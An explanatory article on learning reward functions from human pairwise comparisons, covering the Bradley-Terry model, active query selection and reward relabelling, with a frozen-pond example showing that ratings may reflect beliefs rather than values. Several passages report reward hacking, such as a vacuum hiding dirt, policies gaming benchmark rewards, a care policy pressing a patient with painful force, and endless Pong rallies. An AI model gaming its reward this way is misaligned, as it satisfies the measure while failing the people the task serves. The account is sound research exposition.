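# Learning reward functions from human comparisons, and why they may record what people expect instead of what they value

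## Why a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and a reward function determines its size. In the textbook setting a programmer writes this function, while preference-based reinforcement learning derives it from a person's judgements. That person, the rater, watches two short stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices and trains the agent to maximise the reward.

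Researchers usually treat this learned reward as a measure of what the rater values. They hope it is close to the true reward, a function that would express those values but that the algorithm never has access to. Whether it is close depends on why the rater preferred one clip to another. The rater may have liked the events in the clip, but may also have been guessing what happens after it ends, perhaps with a mistaken idea of how the environment works or what the agent can do. A very small example is enough to introduce the terms needed to distinguish these reasons.

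### The vocabulary, on a frozen pond

A robot stands at a point S on the shore of a frozen pond and has to reach a goal on the far side. It can cross the ice, passing one intermediate point M, or go around by land through two points, L1 and L2. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. If the ice gives way on the step out of M, the run ends and the robot loses another 10.

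A **state** $s_t$ is the agent's situation at step $t$, including everything that matters for its next decision. Here it is just the robot's position. An **action** $a_t$ is what the agent does in that state. At S the robot can choose ice or land, and everywhere else it can only carry on. The **dynamics** $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are the probabilities that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. Every step on land succeeds with probability 1. For the step out of M, the ice always holds in one version of the example and fails half the time in the other. A **policy** $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written as the probability of each action in each state.

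The **reward function** $r(s, a, s')$ gives the number for a single step: −1 for an ordinary one, −1 + 10 = 9 for a step that reaches the goal, −1 − 10 = −11 for a step that ends in a fall. Adding these up over a run gives the **return**, $G = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which so short a journey does not need. The average returns of the two routes are then:

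| Route | Ice always holds | Ice fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross (S, M, goal) | −1 + 9 = 8 | ½ × 8 + ½ × (−1 − 11) = −2 |
| Go round (S, L1, L2, goal) | −1 − 1 + 9 = 7 | −1 − 1 + 9 = 7 |

With a failure probability $p$, crossing returns $8 - 20p$ on average, so it beats the land route only when $p$ is below one in twenty. Two people who want exactly the same thing can therefore rank the routes differently because of a fairly small disagreement about the ice.

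The **value** of a state is the return an agent can expect from there onward under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The value of M is 9 if the ice holds and ½ × 9 + ½ × (−11) = −1 if it fails half the time. The value of L1 is 8 either way. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that the word "value" is awkward, because it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment, and papers on human feedback use both senses and don't always separate them. From here on, the noun "value" has the numerical sense, and the verb "to value" means to care about something.

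An **advantage** compares an action with the alternatives in the same state. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, then $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. A robot that tosses a coin at S to choose between crossing the ice and going round expects a return of 7.5 if the ice holds. Crossing then has an advantage of +0.5, and going round has an advantage of −0.5. Chess annotators use one set of symbols for the quality of a move and another for the quality of a position, as *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) describes. A brilliant move may be the only escape from immediate defeat and still leave the player in a bad position, in which case its advantage is high but the value of the state it leads to is low.

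Raters mostly see **segments**, which are short stretches of states and actions cut from longer runs, written $\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_k)$. A segment's **partial return** is the sum of the rewards inside it, $\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The two possible first steps, from S to M and from S to L1, both have a partial return of −1, whatever the state of the ice, and differ only in where the robot ends up.

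### What goes wrong when people write the reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer has to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the approximation but isn't what people wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, which it can achieve by covering the dirt instead of removing it. This is usually called reward hacking.

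Wirth and colleagues trace other failures to the number of things a written reward has to do. It defines the goal, but it often also has to guide a beginner towards the goal with small intermediate rewards, which can end up competing with the goal itself. It must also assign finite values to outcomes that people refuse to put a number on. One study of cancer treatment, which Fürnkranz and colleagues cite as a "striking though telling example", assigned −60 to the death of the patient. The standard algorithms would not have worked with an infinite penalty, so the penalty had to be finite, but the task gave no reason to choose 60 over another number.

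*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors by type, using nine deliberately flawed rewards in four environments. A designer may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, for instance by giving too much weight to either commuting time or acceleration in a traffic system. The designer may also pick the wrong measurable quantity to stand for a concept, or measure the right one over too small a part of the domain. All of these rewards look reasonable when written down, and the problems appear once an agent optimises them.

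In practice, designers judge a reward by watching the behaviour it produces. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how eight research teams arrived at their rewards. All eight started from a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the trained car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers reviewed fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. A reward tuned this way already depends on human judgements of behaviour, but nobody has written those judgements down, so no one can check afterwards what was being judged.

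Language models now write much of this reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, looks at the result and revises. These rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmark tasks, but the official rewards that the benchmarks use for scoring are unreliable. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies passed 75% on the official reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, so their judgments may reflect personal taste. Stronger evidence comes from two hand-scripted policies in the study, which earn comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed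 on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

A fuller description of the goal does not reliably help either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the objective often produced a reward function no better aligned with it than giving no description, where alignment meant ranking whole runs in the same order as the true reward. Reward functions fitted to pairwise preferences were better aligned. Those preferences came from a known reward function or another language model, so the result shows that comparisons can contain the needed information about the objective, but not how accurately people's comparisons would provide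 it.

### Why compare, when one could demonstrate or score

A person who cannot write a reward function might still be able to show the agent what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of skilled behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several problems with this. Many reward functions fit the same recordings, somebody must be able to perform the task well, and the agent struggles to become better than its teacher. People also often behave differently from how they would want a machine to behave. The method cannot teach a gait to a many-jointed robot that is not shaped like a human, because nobody can demonstrate one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, consider swarms of small robots, for which an expert can hardly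 write a reward or demonstrate the desired behaviour but can often still rank attempts. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare people in this position to sports coaches, who improve athletes whose performances they could never match.

Scoring behavior is easier for a person than demonstrating it, but the person has to score consistently. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that people do not. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish, so two people who agree about which actions are correct can still give different scores. Trainers may also stop praising an action once the agent performs it regularly, so the same action gets a different score later in training.

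People can compare two options without a numerical scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that most football fans would agree that a corner kick is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but could not put numbers on the differences. In Lambert's example, two poems on the same subject have no correct answer to be scored against, but a reader can still prefer one. The method is popular, but the direct evidence that comparing is easier is modest. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people "in some domains" and equally useful for learning what they preferred. Wirth and colleagues note that a ranking contains more information than a choice between two options, but find it unclear whether people can provide the extra information reliably. Watching two clips also takes longer than watching one.

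A choice between two clips also leaves out the size of the difference. On the pond, whether the routes score 8 and 7 or 7 and −2, the answer shows only which route is preferred. To recover the size of the difference, the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links a reward function to the probability of each answer.

The method is about fifteen years old. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot perform whole policies for an expert to rank. The expert needed to know only which behaviour was more able to reach the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Cheng and colleagues with the same idea in the same year. In a simulated maze, with a program acting as the expert, the robot reached the target after 39 performances on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly and fitted nothing to them.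 In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole performances with short segments that shared a starting state, and a simulated expert picked the one closer to what a target policy would have done. Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks and human raters without special expertise, who compared clips of one or two seconds that generally began in different states. Researchers working on language models then adopted the method and gave it the name most people know, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which now also covers other kinds of feedback. Over this period, the question put to the rater changed from which behaviour was more able to reach the goal, to which was closer to a target policy's behaviour, to which was better.

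### Two raters at the pond

Suppose the rater at the pond wants exactly what the reward function expresses, which is a short trip that reaches the goal without a fall. The rater also has a dynamics belief, an estimate of how likely the ice is to hold, which can be too high or too low.

In **case 1**, the ice is safe, but the rater thinks it fails half the time. The rater expects a return of −2 from crossing and 7 from going round, so they prefer the land route. Crossing would have returned 8.

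In **case 2**, the ice fails half the time, but the rater thinks it is safe. The rater expects a return of 8 from crossing and 7 from going round, so they prefer crossing, which actually returns −2 on average.

Now each rater is shown only the two opening steps, S to M and S to L1. Nothing bad happens in either clip, and their partial returns are equal. If the raters judge by where the robot is heading, they still have clear but opposite preferences, although they want the same things. The two sets of answers given to an algorithm don't directly show that the disagreement is about ice.

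Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that even a hand-written reward function is only evidence of what the designer wants, and must be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A comparison is evidence too, and it can reflect what the rater expects as well as what the rater wants. Anyone fitting a reward function to comparisons must therefore first decide what a rater's answer is evidence of.

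## Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

Christiano and colleagues collected answers, fitted the reward model and trained the agent at the same time, so new clips kept coming from an agent that was still changing.

An untrained agent does little worth comparing. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore start by rewarding the agent only for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the comparisons for their robot tasks from the untrained policy, then asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

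### Cutting behaviour into segments

Christiano and colleagues used clips of about a second and a half, which is 15 to 60 time steps for their simulated robots and 25 for Atari games. They had noticed that raters need a while to understand what is happening even in a short clip, and that beyond a certain length, the time per answer grows roughly in proportion to the clip's length. They chose the shortest clips for which this relationship held. Longer clips gave the algorithm more information per clip but less per frame, because each answer covers more steps.

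*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the clips being compared, with the number of questions fixed at 300 per rater. On a simulated running robot, clips of 35 steps or a single step gave faster progress early on, but the gains soon levelled off and clips of 50 steps overtook them. The raters were programs that add up a known reward, so longer clips cannot have helped them understand the scene. More likely, each answer covered more behaviour. People would take longer to watch the longer clips, so the advantage per hour of a rater's time may be smaller.

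Clip length also determines how much a rater has to imagine. A rater who watches the robot's whole trip across the pond can see whether the ice held that time, but one who watches only the first step has to imagine whether it did.

### Wording the question

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they witness in it. They also gave a short list of priorities for each task. For example, a one-legged hopping robot should above all move to the right, and raters use its height to break ties. In the Atari games, raters should ignore how the agent got into its situation and how many lives it has left. If a clip begins after the agent has died, they should treat it as average play.

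These instructions in effect ask raters to compare partial returns. The Atari raters first had to play each game for five minutes, because it is hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Playing helps them judge what they see, but it also gives them a belief about the game's dynamics, which may still affect their comparisons despite the instructions.

Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The algorithm discards every "can't tell" and records a tie as half a vote for each clip. A tie shows that the two clips are about equally good, whereas a forced choice would add a random answer to the data. Lee and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, programs that know the true reward but each have one human failing. Some choose with random noise, give the wrong answer 10% of the time, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Others declare a tie when the partial returns are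 close, or skip a pair when neither clip is any good. On a hard task, walking with a four-legged robot, the raters that tied or skipped were more useful than one that always picked the clip with the higher partial return. Wrong answers often did serious damage. It therefore seems sensible to let people decline to choose, although a tired person may declare a tie to save effort, while a program does so only when the clips are close.

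### Choosing which pairs to show

A thousand segments make almost half a million pairs, and a rater may see only a few hundred of them. The simplest way to choose those pairs is at random. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared each new run with a few randomly drawn earlier ones and found that this worked satisfactorily.

Christiano and colleagues instead fitted several reward functions to the answers and used them to choose which pairs to show the rater. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each function to predict the rater's choices, and selected the pairs for which the predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection.

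Another common rule is to choose pairs whose predicted answer is closest to fifty-fifty. Kaufmann and colleagues object that a prediction can be close to fifty-fifty either because the algorithm hasn't learned enough yet or because the clips are about equally good. In the second case, the question is hard for the rater and the algorithm learns little from the answer.

Information gain separates these two reasons. Suppose the algorithm keeps a collection of candidate reward functions $\theta$ that are all plausible given the answers so far, and that under candidate $\theta$ the rater picks the first clip with probability $p_\theta$. The expected information from asking, in bits, is

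$$\text{gain} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) interprets the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty. If every candidate predicts 50%, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half the candidates predict 95% and the other half 5%, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. This measure favors questions that are easy for the person to answer but whose answers are hard for the algorithm to predict.

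The evidence that clever selection pays off is mixed:

- Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of maintaining a collection of candidates on twelve simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. Information gain was the only rule with which all five did at least as well as with random pairs.
- Adikari and colleagues found only a modest gain from picking uncertain pairs, and segment length mattered more.
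- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. It did help with one small model, which lost much of its general ability in some of the runs with random pairs. They tested only one selection rule.

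Kaufmann and colleagues list other considerations, such as whether the clips resemble what the agent currently does, whether the questions in a batch are varied, and how long the rater waits for the next question. They conclude that researchers still do not know which rule suits which situation.

All of these calculations also depend on the preference model. In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the simulated raters drew their answers from the same formula that the selection rule used, but people may not follow that formula. On the pond, if all the candidates had converged on the true reward, each would predict an even split between the two opening steps, so the information gain from comparing them would be zero. Yet both raters clearly prefer one step to the other.

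### From partial returns to probabilities

Most of this work uses the preference model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ the partial return it gives to segment $\sigma$. Suppose the rater perceives each partial return with a random error $\epsilon$ and picks the clip that seems better. The rater then prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$, written $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$, whenever $\hat R(\sigma^1) + \epsilon_1 > \hat R(\sigma^2) + \epsilon_2$, so

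$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = P\big(\epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1 < \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2).$$

What remains is to choose a distribution for the errors. If they are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability becomes

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \Lambda(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

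Only the difference in summed rewards matters. Solving for it gives $\Delta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds.

| Difference in partial return | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferring the better clip | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99.3% |

Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Assuming normally distributed errors would instead give Thurstone's older model, which has a similar interpretation. The assumption that raters judge clips by their partial returns matters more than the choice of error distribution. The same logistic curve also works with other quantities, such as regret, in place of the partial return.

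### The loss and its gradient

Let $\mu$ be 1 if the rater preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ for a tie. The fit minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \Big[\mu \ln \Lambda(\Delta) + (1 - \mu) \ln\big(1 - \Lambda(\Delta)\big)\Big].$$

Apart from ties, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of all the answers, so the minimum is the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. Since $\Lambda'(\Delta) = \Lambda(\Delta)(1-\Lambda(\Delta))$, the derivative for a single answer simplifies to the prediction minus the answer:

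$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = \Lambda(\Delta) - \mu.$$

If the reward function is a neural network with parameters $\psi$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\psi L = \big(\Lambda(\Delta) - \mu\big)\Big(\sum_{t \in \sigma^1} \nabla_\psi \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in \sigma^2} \nabla_\psi \hat r_t\Big).$$

Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater will prefer the first clip, and the rater picks it. The update raises the reward of every step in the first clip and lowers the reward of every step in the second, all with a weight of 0.5. If the prediction had been 95%, the weight would be 0.05. One answer doesn't show which of the 25 steps in a clip made it better. The algorithm can infer that only from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

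Bewley and colleagues, who learn the reward as a small decision tree that people can read, also used a cruder loss that counts only how often the tree predicts the wrong preference. This loss suited growing the tree step by step, but it ignores the strength of a preference, treating a majority of 51 in 100 the same as a majority of 99 in 100.

### Keeping the fit stable

When every rater prefers the same clip, the loss has no minimum, because the predicted probability of that preference reaches 100% only if the difference between the two clips' rewards is infinite. Further training therefore keeps pushing the rewards apart. Regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, limits this. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training so that the loss on held-out answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

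Their learned reward is an average over an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so the networks tend to disagree more where there are fewer answers. The algorithm puts the networks' outputs on a common scale before averaging them, because otherwise the network with the largest outputs would dominate. Zhou and Biyik track a probability distribution over reward functions in a 200-dimensional space instead of training several networks. They can draw as many candidate reward functions from it as they like, and their method ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five.

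Christiano and colleagues also allowed for random answers. Under the logistic curve, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference grows, but people press the wrong key at a fairly constant rate even when the choice is obvious. The algorithm therefore assumes that 10% of answers are coin tosses:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = 0.9\,\Lambda(\Delta) + 0.05.$$

Without this allowance, one mistaken answer on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 would add about 10 to the loss, and fitting the model would distort other rewards to reduce it. With the allowance, no single answer can add more than $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$.

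### A hundred raters at the pond

Suppose 100 raters see the two opening steps on the pond, from S onto the ice at M and from S to L1 on the long road, and 73 of them prefer the step onto the ice. Each clip is one step long, so the only quantity to fit is the difference between two rewards, $\Delta = \hat r(S \to M) - \hat r(S \to L1)$. The loss and its derivative are

$$L(\Delta) = -73 \ln \Lambda(\Delta) - 27 \ln\big(1 - \Lambda(\Delta)\big), \qquad L'(\Delta) = 100\,\Lambda(\Delta) - 73.$$

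At $\Delta = 0$ the prediction is 50% and the derivative is −23. Moving against the derivative with a step size of 0.04 takes $\Delta$ to 0.92, where the derivative has shrunk to −1.5, and then to 0.98. It reaches zero when the prediction is exactly 73%:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{73}{27} \approx 0.99.$$

With the allowance for random answers, the result would be 1.13. Either way, the learned reward is about one point higher for the step onto the ice than for the step onto the road.

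In the true reward, both steps are worth −1. If raters chose by partial return, they would be equally likely to pick either step, and 73 votes out of 100 for one of them would be very unlikely. The fitted difference is about one point, with a standard error of about 0.23, so it is clearly above zero. Asking 10,000 raters would reduce the error, but the difference would stay about the same if they split in the same proportion. The algorithm fitted these answers correctly. Something made the step onto the ice look better to most raters, and the algorithm recorded its effect as reward for that step.

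### What the answers cannot determine

Even perfect answers to unlimited questions leave some things open. Suppose both clips are $k$ steps long and we add a constant $c$ to the reward of every step. Both partial returns rise by $kc$ and their difference stays the same:

$$\big(\hat R(\sigma^1) + kc\big) - \big(\hat R(\sigma^2) + kc\big) = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2).$$

The predicted answers therefore stay the same, and no number of equal-length comparisons can determine $c$. But $c$ can still change what the agent should do. On the pond with safe ice, it raises the return of the two-step crossing from 8 to $8 + 2c$ and that of the three-step land route from 7 to $7 + 3c$. When $c$ is above 1, the land route has the higher return because its extra step adds another $c$. At $c = 2$, for example, the land route returns 13 and the crossing returns 12.

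The constant does no harm if all runs last equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Christiano and colleagues made runs equally long by removing every ending that depended on the agent's behaviour, though they did so because an early ending would have revealed something about the task. They also shifted the learned reward to an average of zero, a convention that provides no information about the rater. Bewley and colleagues use another convention, in which the estimated returns of all runs have the same sign. If the compared clips differed in length, the constant would no longer cancel, and the rater's answers would provide information about it.

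The scale of the reward is open too. Many versions of the model include a coefficient $\beta$ for how consistently the rater chooses:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \Lambda(\beta \Delta).$$

The answers depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A split of 73 to 27 fits a reward difference of about 1 with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of about 10 with more erratic raters, at $\beta = 0.1$, equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating $\beta$ requires calibration questions for which the rater's reward function is already known, and for most tasks nobody has such questions. The ambiguity often doesn't matter, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But if a designer adds a hand-written safety penalty to the learned reward, the penalty may be far too large or too small.

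All information about the size of a difference comes from inconsistency in the answers. If a rater always answers consistently, we learn only the order of their preferences. When many people answer, the inconsistency may come from disagreement between them. The 27 raters who preferred the road may have been unsure, or they may have been certain and disagreed with the other 73. The formula gives the same fitted difference in both cases. When Zhou and Biyik fitted answers from a crowd of people instead of a single simulated rater, none of their five methods predicted the answers well, which they attribute to the mixture of different preferences.

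### How many answers are enough

Kaufmann and colleagues report data sets of tens to millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. They estimated that 5,000 answers, at three to five seconds each, would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The recent budgets of 60 and 300 questions are much smaller, but programs answered those questions, so the answers had no human errors of attention or understanding.

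In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from a small number of questions by influencing the behaviour shown in the clips. Until the questions run out, the agent seeks out situations where its estimates are uncertain, and the algorithm favours pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the whole system learned from fewer interactions, on average, than earlier methods. Again, a program with access to the true reward answered the questions.

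Collecting more answers usually helps the reward model more than collecting cleaner ones. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which people who judged the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time. In one of them, leaving out low-confidence answers generally did not improve the reward model.

### Rankings, and models as raters

A rater can also rank several clips at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best clip, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and so on. For $K$ clips in order from best to worst,

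$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \cdots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat R(\sigma^j)}}.$$

With two clips, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. One can also split a ranking of four clips into the six pairwise preferences it implies and fit those with the usual loss.

Long rankings tire people but not automated raters. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), to rank pictures of a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after training, averaged over five runs, with the standard error. The methods in the first four rows each collected four pairs or rankings per round of training.

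| What the model provided | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two pictures | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| The same, after a written analysis | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| A ranking of four, fitted as a whole | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| A ranking of four, split into six pairs | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
| No answers, trained on the true reward | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

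Rankings showed no clear advantage over single comparisons here, although each ranking contains six comparisons. After correcting for the number of tests, Katkuri and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between fitting rankings whole and splitting them into pairs. With only five runs per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The model's choices trained the robot about as well as the true reward did on the drawer task, but much less well on the other two tasks.

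To help the model, Katkuri and colleagues also tried various camera positions and made the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. The models they tested had particular trouble judging scenes in which the robot grasps something, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in a preliminary test.

They also asked the model a different question from the one Christiano and colleagues asked people. The model saw still pictures instead of clips, and ranked them by visible progress, such as how far the drawer was open. A still picture contains no events to judge. Progress describes how good the robot's situation is, which is closer to the value of a state than to the reward for a step. The algorithm nevertheless treats the rankings as judgments about reward.

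## Training the agent on the learned reward

With a fitted reward model, the agent can practise without a person watching. It acts, the reward model scores each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. As the policy improves, the agent behaves in ways that nobody has compared yet. The rater therefore compares new clips, the system refits the reward model to the old and new answers together, and the agent trains on the updated version. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, the agent keeps training while the rater compares clips.

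### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Most agents choose actions using an estimate of how much reward will follow. When the reward function changes, that estimate is still based on the old function. Suppose an early reward model gives the robot at the pond one more point for stepping onto the ice than for taking the road, and a later version reverses this. By then the robot may have almost stopped trying the road, so it gathers little of the experience it needs to correct its estimate.

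The learned reward changes during training, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from behaviour the current policy has just produced. For the simulated robots, they also tuned a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring as the reward changes. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on a first batch of human comparisons before the agent started, because an agent that follows an untrained model might settle permanently into a bad policy.

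Such algorithms use each piece of experience once and need a great deal of it. Other algorithms keep every step in a store, the replay buffer, and learn from it repeatedly. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward at the time and the next state. Leaving out discounting, the agent adjusts its estimates until

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx \hat r_t + V(s_{t+1}).$$

If the reward model has changed ten times, the stored $\hat r_t$ come from ten different reward functions, so the agent isn't maximising any one of them. The resulting errors also spread between states, because the estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next.

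*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by relabelling. After every refit, the algorithm runs all the stored steps through the new reward model and overwrites the old scores. Relabelling requires no new answers or practice, because the stored states and actions are still an accurate record of what happened. It clearly improved learning on a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk. In three walking and running tasks, the full method, with 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained directly on that reward.

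Relabelling only updates the scores of stored steps to match the latest reward model, so any errors in that model carry over to the scores.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the score blacked out in the games. They hid the true reward from the agents trained on people's answers and used it only to measure those agents' performance. For comparison, they trained other agents on answers from a program that always picks the clip with the higher partial return, and others directly on the true reward.

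On the robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to come close to training on the true reward. A person's answer was worth somewhere between half as much as the program's and just as much. The games were harder, and the results varied:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 answers from the program matched or came close to the true reward |
| Seaquest, Qbert | The program's answers worked almost as well in the end, but more slowly; with people's answers the agent never passed Qbert's first level |
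| Space Invaders, Breakout | The agent improved a lot but never caught up with training on the true reward |
| Enduro | People's answers trained a better driver than the true reward did with a comparable algorithm |

In most games, training on people's answers worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons: raters made mistakes, contractors judged differently from one another, and answers arrived in bursts and so covered too narrow a range of situations. For Qbert, they suspect that short clips are confusing. All of the results with human answers come from single runs, and one of the researchers stood in for the contractors on two robot tasks, so small differences between people and the program mean little.

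The researchers then trained behaviours that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800, and a car in the game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. Four years later, Lee and colleagues trained a backflip with 50 comparisons, which they also made themselves.

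Surprisingly, robots trained with 1,400 answers from the program did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is positive for any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. A clip contains both the rewarded moment and the steps that led up to it, and fitting raises the learned reward for all of them. The agent is then rewarded earlier, for steps that lead towards the high reward, which makes learning easier.

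People can have the same effect on purpose. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but raters tended to favour any progress towards passing. For a four-legged robot, the instructions told raters to prefer an upright posture, and their answers trained it much better than the program's answers did.

These agents did better, but the learned reward wasn't necessarily a better measure of the goal. If the explanation is right, part of the learned reward reflected what usually came next, even when the program giving the answers made no predictions. At the pond, a robot that usually reached the goal after stepping onto the ice would earn learned reward for that step, and would keep earning it after the ice had thinned.

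### Errors that the agent finds

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. The agents did badly, sometimes in strange ways. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The program's comparisons were all correct, but they covered only the behaviour of agents at the start of training, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them.

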